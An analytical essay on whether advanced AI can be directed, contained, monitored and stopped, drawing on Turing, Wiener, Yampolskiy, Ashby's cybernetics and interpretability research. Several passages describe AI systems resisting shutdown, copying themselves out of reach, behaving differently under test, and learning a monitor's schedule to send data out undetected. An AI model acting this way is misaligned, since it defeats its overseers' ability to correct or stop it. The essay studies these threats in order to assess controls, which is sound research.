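# Can advanced AI be controlled? The evidence on understanding, containing and stopping it

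## What it means to control an AI system, and who assumes it can be done

Controllability is the ability of people to direct, limit, correct and stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system, including when the system would otherwise do something else. A pocket calculator is easy to control, but control becomes difficult with systems that handle many kinds of task. It becomes harder as developers work towards general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones (researchers dispute the exact definition). Many plans for advanced AI assume that people will be able to keep such systems within limits and switch them off. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is sound, partly because people use the word "control" for several different things.

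### Models, weights and agents

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves someone can usually find the line responsible. An AI model is a large network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write for policymakers, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising others. Nobody writes down the model's behaviour at any stage. The developer ends up with a set of weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. If anyone may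 download the weights, the model is called open-weight.

Training therefore shapes behaviour only indirectly, and the result can differ from what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "fetch the coin" and "go there" had led to the same behaviour, so the researchers needed a test that separated the two to see which one the system had learned.

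A model alone turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a way to run code, so that it can take actions over many steps. An agent can act on a mistaken output before anyone has read it.

### Directing, containing, watching and stopping

Directing a system means getting it to do what its operators intend. Containing it means keeping its effects within set limits, such as an isolated computer or network. One example is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model's actions should not escape. Monitoring a system means observing what it does closely and quickly enough to intervene. Stopping it requires the technical means, authority and practice to halt the system and all its copies in time, which engineers might call shutdown capacity.

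People can succeed at one of directing, containing or stopping an AI system and fail at another. The developer of an open-weight model that follows instructions faithfully has directed it well but cannot stop it, because nobody can recall weights after release and users can run them where no one is monitoring. A model that gives useless answers on an isolated machine is easy to contain and unplug, but it doesn't do the job. Containment also depends on what the model can access. An agent with access to cloud computing may be able to set up new computing resources for itself, while a customer-service chatbot running the same model lacks that opportunity.

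The difference between monitoring a machine and being able to stop it has been familiar since the 1960s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. An operator may have a working off switch and still, in Wiener's words, "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also described the opposite problem, in which a driver sees a wall and reacts but still hits it.

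Even perfect directing would not make the other parts of control unnecessary. A system that always did what its operators intended would halt when they asked, as long as it stayed in their hands. Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct or stop it, and shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays a switch-off. But the operators would have to watch the system to know that it was perfectly directed, and a copy in a stranger's hands would follow the stranger's instructions.

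Loss of control is a situation in which a system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, use a stricter definition, reserving the term for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. An agent that acted outside its limits for a weekend before its operators stopped it would meet the first definition but not the second. The Singapore document adds that people might also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing a highly autonomous system.

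### Four grades of obedience

Directing an AI system can take several forms. Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes four grades of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and continues to the first rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, and drives to the gym because it judges that the passenger could use a workout.

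Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that no grade on this scale offers both control and safety. He argues that people in charge will sometimes give contradictory or malicious orders, and that putting a machine in charge takes control away from people. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument in Daily Philosophy, he treats the two middle grades as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

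That conclusion follows only if control means nothing more than directing. A taxi passenger leaves the driving to someone else but can still get out. People could likewise let a machine make nearly every decision and keep the power to stop it, but Yampolskiy expects that this power would not last. He regards isolation, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as temporary measures at best against a system much more intelligent than the people who run it. The disagreement is then about whether people could still stop such a system, and the taxi comparison doesn't settle that.

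### Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea that people could simply switch off an unruly machine goes back to the first years of electronic computing. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked where people would be if machines came to think better than they do. Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected them to feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing assumed the switch would work only to make this other point and gave no argument that it would, though readers sometimes take the remark as confidence in it.

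In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing also held that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but that they need not know what the consequences of the order will be, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. The comparison fits modern training rather well.

Wiener rejected what he described as a common assumption, that a machine produces only what its makers put into it and that its operation must therefore stay "at any time open to human interference". He cited checkers programs that used the record of past games to change how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. People could still unplug these programs, so the example shows people losing the ability to predict a machine, but not the ability to stop it.

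His argument about speed is stronger, because it applies even if the machine is not clever. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished the task. If they cannot interfere in time, control depends entirely on having directed the machine properly at the start, so they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

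The British mathematician I. J. Good made control a condition of his forecast about machine intelligence. His 1965 article defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, reproduces the passage. According to an essay on Gizmodo, people who quote the forecast almost always leave out the condition.

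Good's condition is also strange, because humans would get their instructions for controlling the machine from the machine itself, and those instructions would be useful only if it were already docile.

### Where the assumption sits today

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that twelve companies issued or revised a frontier AI safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to handle the dangers of stronger models. The developer generally tests a model for dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards where the tests call for them, and keeps monitoring after release. This approach assumes that the tests reveal the dangers that matter, that the safeguards hold, and that the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

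The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded. It describes alignment, the effort to make systems pursue what their developers intend, as an open scientific problem, and research on managing possibly misaligned systems as in its early stages. It also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the strict sense, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025 and so did not consider the containment failures of 2026.

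Legislators also assume that AI systems can be controlled. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides that people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, and kill-switch bills elsewhere are based on the same idea. But a switch that a company installs to comply with such a law cannot stop a system that has copies in places the company does not know about.

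### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy objects that all of this rests on a premise nobody has established. Computer scientists, he argues, normally check that a problem is not one of the unsolvable ones before they invest in solving it. For the control problem he found no proof of solvability, and no rigorous argument either. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, takes the argument to its practical end: without proof that people can control AI, nobody should develop it. (The same announcement also has him asking for more money for safety research and for consideration of partial bans, which is a good deal milder.)

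But an unproven claim may still be true, as several people Yampolskiy quotes had already pointed out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, noted that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that people usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, so early failure is weak evidence of anything. Tobias Baumann pointed out that designers can shape a machine's internals however they like and need only one approach that works. He put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at 90%, or 80% once he allowed for people who disagreed with him. Yampolskiy calls such statements personal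 opinions, which seems fair, at least for the percentages.

Yampolskiy finds a lack of proof or rigour on his own side too, and he sets out to supply the missing impossibility proofs. His framing limits what those proofs can show about present systems. He targets a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, on the ground that whoever solved the hardest case could handle the easier ones. That is true, but failure at the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are impossible. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves for later work everything between that program and superintelligence, including every system now in use. He also counts anything less than 100% safety as failure where human survival is at stake, though hardly anyone who calls control feasible promises complete safety.

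Another reply is that people have proved few technologies safe before using them. Engineers built steam engines and aeroplanes without such a proof, and after some failed, they built better ones. I think this is a good reply as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. It does not answer the worry about superintelligence, where, as Yampolskiy notes, people may get only one attempt.

High-risk industries mostly require evidence of safety, though not proof. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), in industries with mature risk management the developer or manufacturer must show that its activities keep risks below an acceptable level. *Safety Cases* (2024) adopts a method from six British industries, in which the developer sets out structured evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. It seems right to place this burden on developers, but AI developers may be unable to meet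 it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting development above a threshold of computing power without such evidence, and criticizes company policies for reversing the burden of proof by letting development continue until a danger has appeared. But it also acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If that is still true, requiring such evidence would be much like banning the systems covered.

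The evidence gathered so far does not free either side from having to prove its case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and gives this as a reason to continue monitoring and research. Nor is that finding good evidence that people could stop a system that did escape its limits.

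Each kind of available evidence can settle part of the question. Conceptual work can clarify whether control requires a theory of intelligence. Measurements can establish how well people explain and predict current models, though the next model may differ. A proof is final only within its definitions, so proving that no guarantee can cover every possible system may not rule out a guarantee for a particular one. Formal models identify the conditions under which a machine would accept being switched off, but someone has to check whether real machines meet them. An experiment can show that a system resists shutdown, but a test that finds no resistance covers only the conditions tested. A single incident report can refute the claim that a given barrier holds, while months without incidents can't prove it. Observing systems in use can show how long it takes to halt one that people have come to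 depend on. Surveys record what experts and the public believe, which is evidence about AI only to the extent that respondents have evidence for their beliefs. Analyzing safeguards in advance can identify a copy of the system that nobody can reach or a shutdown order that nobody has authority to give, but someone still has to test whether the shutdown works.

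## Whether there is a theory of general intelligence, and whether control needs one

Researchers have offered many definitions of intelligence, but no theory of it that would help with control. Such a theory would let people predict, from how developers built and trained a system, what it will be able to do and what it will do with those abilities.

Psychologists have a statistical notion of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to this work.

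### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, compared psychologists' definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions based on what it has seen and done so far, even a person pressing buttons. The environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for an agent that always guesses two.

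$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. $E$ is the infinite set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, with the simple ones counting most.

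Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because nobody can compute $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without being able to confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable for this reason and try to build a practical test from it.

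The weights are also open to dispute. $K$ depends on the programming language, although changing the language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable languages, but a difference of 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. They justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this use of the razor.

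Even a computable $\Upsilon$ would be little help to someone trying to control a machine. It scores an agent that is already specified, so it cannot be used to predict when a developer will build one with a given score. Two agents with equal totals may also be good at different things. And the formula leaves out any goals of the agent's own, since the environment supplies the goal as reward. The system that ignored the moved coin and went to the coin's old spot had learned a goal that differed from its reward, and an operator most needs to know about that kind of gap.

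### Learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at known tasks is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

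$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in a chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving a task, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the system started with and what the training situations required. $P$ measures the relevant knowledge built in at the start, and $E$ measures the relevant new information received in training. Other things being equal, a system that needs twice as much knowledge and practice for the same result gets half the score. Chollet measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity too, so people can only approximate his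 score.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to put every possible mind on one scale. He thinks human intelligence is specialized, as human bodies are. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest. He also thinks "general" always means general over some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range people can sensibly measure.

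Chollet's definition doesn't cover what a system will do with its skills. He assumes that the system aims to produce skilled programs, but he does "not attempt to model why" it should. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves open whether performing tasks on request is enough for general intelligence. The paper warns that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

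Those tests, the ARC-AGI series, also show that Chollet's definition is little help in predicting when AI systems will improve. The third edition puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments. In spring 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, a jump that Chollet's formula gave no reason to expect within months.

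Success on one edition also does not guarantee success on another. In October 2026, ARC Prize recorded that Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the first edition and 0.42% on the third, although both are supposed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychometrics to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the score.

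| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

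The total score can mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system could earn nine points for speed yet retain nothing new between sessions, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

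A harder problem is that the categories come from people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that being good at one task often predicts being good at similar tasks in people, but often doesn't in AI. Apple researchers found that the models they tested did worse at simple arithmetic problems about picking kiwis when the question mentioned that some of the fruit were small. Those models are old now, but Muse Spark, a recent model, has similarly uneven scores.

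In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They based this on the difficulty of the remaining problems, such as long-term memory, and not on any account of how training produces abilities. In August 2026 the project's page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for newer models.

The definition leaves out what a system tries to do with its abilities, as well as some of the abilities that matter most for control. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, AI that can acquire resources and defend its own existence, and AI that can do all of AI research without people. They expect that some of these could arrive before AGI. If so, a system could become very hard to contain while its AGI score was still well below 100%.

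There may be no single thing for a theory of general intelligence to describe. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who take intelligence to be one universal capacity, from pluralists, who take it to be many capacities that depend on context. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a version of pluralism in which general intelligence is real but can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. If the pluralists are right, there may never be a single theory of intelligence, and people who want one before they trust any controls would do better to ask for reliable predictions about particular systems.

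### The argument from ignorance

Several prominent arguments for stopping or delaying advanced AI start from this lack of a theory. Put as premises, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has a theory that predicts, from the way developers make an AI system, what it will be able to do and what it will do with its abilities.
2. Without such a theory, nobody can reliably predict how a much more capable system will behave in situations that nobody has tested.
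3. People can control a system in those situations only if they can predict its behaviour there.
4. Losing control of a very capable system might be impossible to reverse, so people should not rely on control that they cannot demonstrate beforehand.
5. Therefore people should not assume that they will be able to control such a system.

The conclusion is modest. It does not follow that control is impossible, only that nobody is entitled to plan on it.

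*The Compendium*, a long argument about extinction risk, states the starting premise almost word for word: "humanity lacks a formal theory of intelligence". *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to the conclusion: "We have no method to currently control an entity with greater intelligence than us." It adds that people cannot currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be. Connor Leahy called for a science of intelligence when discussing *The Compendium* in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

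Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AIs rather than craft them, and don't understand what the resulting weights do. They compare the field to alchemy and a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch. They also claim that a grown mind will almost certainly want things its makers did not intend. That claim goes well beyond saying that engineers don't understand AI, so it needs its own evidence.

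The premise that no predictive theory exists seems correct, at least for the definitions above. *The Compendium* infers from this that people must go by the observed rise in capabilities, and then predicts that AGI would quickly become superintelligence and threaten extinction. But someone without a theory should be unsure about that prediction too. Those who doubt control can fairly reply that their case requires only a serious possibility of disaster, whereas a plan that depends on control needs control to work. That reply supports caution, but not a confident prediction of extinction.

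The inference that we can't predict how an AI will behave because we have no theory of general intelligence is weaker. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain its main action until 1971. In the meantime, doctors could predict what it would do from its effects on earlier patients. Employers and courts likewise manage people without an agreed theory of human intelligence. These predictions work because the next patient or employee resembles earlier ones. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that matter, and it may face situations that no tester thought of. Experience can therefore replace theory to some extent, but we have to measure how far it does so for today's models.

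The warning about irreversible failure matters most for systems that could prevent their own correction. It matters much less for a company's chatbot that gives a wrong refund, because the company can correct the mistake the next day. For systems that could prevent correction, the argument depends on whether control requires prediction. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, has two well-known results on this.

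### What a regulator has to know

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a machine can go wrong in 12 ways and its operator has 3 responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, each of the 12 faults leads to a different outcome. Any given outcome can then occur at most once under each response, so it can take care of at most 3 faults, and the operator can't confine the machine to fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In general, if $D$, $R$ and $O$ are the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes:

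$$\log O \geq \log D - \log R$$

Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety" implies that the operator would need 12 responses, and a way to tell the faults apart, to hold the machine to a single good outcome.

The law seems to make it hard to direct a system that can do far more things than its operators can think of. It demands much less of operators who only need to stop the system, because it applies only when different faults lead to different outcomes under the same response. Cutting the power turns all 12 faults into the same outcome, a machine that is off, so one response is enough and the operator needn't know which fault occurred. This exception disappears if the system can affect whether the off switch works, for instance by running a copy elsewhere, because the same response then leads to different outcomes again.

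Ashby's later paper with Roger Conant, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), proves something narrower than its title. Taken literally, the title would mean that nobody could control an AI without something like a model of it. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state of the system, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever is already more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome in each state. They may still alternate between actions that lead to that outcome, but alternating achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby called that assignment of actions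 to states a model.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. A list of which button to press in each state would qualify, even if its user did not know why it worked. "Good" is also weak, since it refers to how predictable the outcome is, and a heating system that reliably let the pipes freeze would produce a very predictable outcome. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby did not prove their title's claim even in their own terms, because the result covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original formulation assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) judges the theorem's premises very unlikely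 to hold in real settings. Despite these criticisms, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still states the theorem as the claim that every good regulator must contain a model.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that needs fewer assumptions. They call something a good regulator if it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states whenever they start in a suitable part of that set. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem is compatible with devices that work with no apparent model inside. It does not support the idea that people need a theory of intelligence before they can control an intelligent machine.

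### Thermostats and steam engines

A thermostat is about the simplest example. Suppose it turns a heater on when the room falls below 20°C and off when the room rises above 22°C. It is 0°C outside, and each minute the room loses 1% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, or about 0.2°C. The heater adds 0.4°C a minute, so the room warms by about 0.2°C a minute with the heater on and cools at about the same rate with it off. The temperature moves back and forth between the two limits.

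Now someone opens a window, and the rate of loss rises from 1% to 1.5%. At 20°C the room loses 0.3°C a minute, so with the heater on it warms by only 0.1°C a minute. The heater runs for longer, but the room stays between 20°C and 22°C. The thermostat has no information about the window, the weather or the physics of heat. It measures how far the room is from the target temperature and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers call this feedback, and it is why people can control many things they understand poorly.

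Feedback can still fail. If the temperature outside drops to −10°C with the window still open, the room loses 0.45°C a minute at 20°C, which is more than the heater can add, and it cools to about 17°C even with the heater at full power. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, it heats a hot room. If somebody puts the sensor beside a lamp, the sensor stays warm while the room goes cold. So the designer has to know which way the controls push, how strong they are, how quickly things can go wrong, and whether the sensor measures what matters. That is far less than a theory of heat, but for an AI system each of these may be hard to establish, especially whether its visible behaviour is a good measure of what it would do elsewhere.

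People likewise built and controlled steam engines long before they had a theory of the engine or its controller. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theoretical analysis of heat engines in 1824. In 1788, James Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of spinning weights that closed the steam valve as the engine sped up. Eighty years later, James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of when governors are stable.

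They also had many boiler explosions. The worst American case, on the river steamer *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than a thousand people. Earlier explosions had already led the US government to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, and since 1852 Congress had required inspectors to test steamboat boilers under pressure. The problem came less from a lack of theory than from captains under commercial pressure running boilers too hard and owners patching boilers they should have replaced.

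The history supports the claim that control can come before theory, but engineers needed decades of failures to learn it. The lessons they learned remained valid, and a boiler did not behave differently because an inspector was testing it.

### When the system can model its controller

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes at length the control engineer Edwin Chong, who describes the AI control problem as "one of controlling controllers". He finds this not all that different in principle from problems in control textbooks, and he thinks control engineers could help with it. Ordinary engineering covers machines that regulate other machines, but textbook disturbances, such as an open window, don't depend on what the controller is about to do, whereas a capable AI system could form an accurate picture of its monitors and act on it.

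For example, suppose a system can send data out by two channels, and its monitor has time to check only one each day. If the system's choice has nothing to do with the monitor's, the monitor can follow a fixed schedule and catch half of all attempts. If the system is trying to avoid detection and has worked out the schedule, the monitor catches none. A fixed response, which was the best that Conant and Ashby's regulator could do, is the worst option against such a system. If the monitor instead chooses a channel at random each day, it catches each attempt with a probability of one half, however clever the system is, and the chance of missing ten attempts in a row is less than one in a thousand.

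Intelligence doesn't help an AI predict a fair coin, so a monitor that flips one to choose which of two channels to watch can work even against a much cleverer AI. But this method helps only if the monitor can recognise an attempt, the AI has no third channel, and an early success does no lasting damage. If one successful attempt could put a copy of the AI out of reach, a one-half chance of missing it is far too high.

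*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that control of a superintelligence would be a losing contest of this kind whatever the initial constraints, because the machine would be faster than its controllers and better at strategy. The argument is good if the machine is trying to win, but it leaves open whether there has to be a contest. A system can also use a model of its operators to work out what they want and to help them correct it, as a good employee does. We can't infer which use a machine will make of such a model from its ability to build one, or from the definitions of intelligence above.

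### AI as a normal technology

The fullest reply to the argument from ignorance is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI using the kinds of methods they have used with earlier technologies, without a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence. They still consider AI a major technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet.

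Part of their case is that the adoption of useful AI products takes decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They separate adoption from progress in AI methods and from the development of the products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect slow adoption to give people time to find and fix faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may be extremely good at solving problems and still be unable to do much harm if nobody gives it money, credentials or authority. Controlling AI then means limiting the power people give it. They criticise the assumption that the only options are a perfectly aligned machine and a human who approves every action. Their intermediate options are audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a process when readings go out of range, and the computer security rule that a program should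 have only the access it needs for its task. They expect much of human work to become supervising AI.

They accept that a system might deceive people by behaving well in tests and badly once it has power, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Defenders can look inside the model, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and put safeguards downstream, where they work even if the model is hostile. A system would also have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

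This is a strong reply to the premise that people can control only what they can predict. Like the off switch in Ashby's table, limits on access give acceptable results across many behaviours that nobody foresaw. A program without the password to a bank account can't empty the account by guessing what its owner is thinking. Such limits don't depend on a theory of intelligence, so the argument from ignorance, as stated above, fails for any system whose limits hold.

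The reply about speed is less convincing. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow a developer that tests and uses its newest models in its own offices, where the models may have access to powerful computers months before customers can use the models. Safeguards there have to work before society has had decades to adjust.

A similar objection applies to trust built up in minor jobs. Good behaviour in those jobs is evidence about a more important job only if the system would behave the same way in both, and a system that can recognise which jobs are minor might not. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can examine the model's internals, so their case depends on how well interpretability research, the study of those internals, works.

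Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on companies not wanting to deploy systems they can't control. That is often true, since an unreliable product loses customers and attracts lawsuits. But steamboat owners did not want explosions either, and they kept running worn boilers because faster trips made more money and most trips ended safely. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulators can change those incentives. Congress eventually did so for steamboats, but boilers were not getting more powerful every few months while it deliberated.

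## How well today's models can be explained and predicted

Anyone who holds a model's weights can inspect every number in it and record every step of its calculations. Interpretability research tries to do the harder job of working out what those numbers mean. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it to catch models that behave well only in tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes it can do the same, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) he called for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI.

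Operators also need to know what the next model will be able to do, since they have to build its safeguards before it arrives. Researchers have made uneven progress on explanation and prediction.

### Reading internal states

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a formula that researchers fit to separate the activations of texts that have some property, such as being in French, from those of texts that lack it. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. But a probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

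Researchers looking for concepts that nobody has named in advance have to deal with superposition. A network can represent more concepts, or features, than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each entry by looking at which texts activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the dictionary covered at most about 3% of the model's features.

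A newer method looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The fraction measures how much a small change in these activations would alter the final layer at token $t'$, which is either the same token or a later one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over token positions and a thousand text samples. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model produce, either immediately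 or later in the text.

The list for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The changed answer shows that the model was using the "spider" pattern, which a probe alone could not have established.

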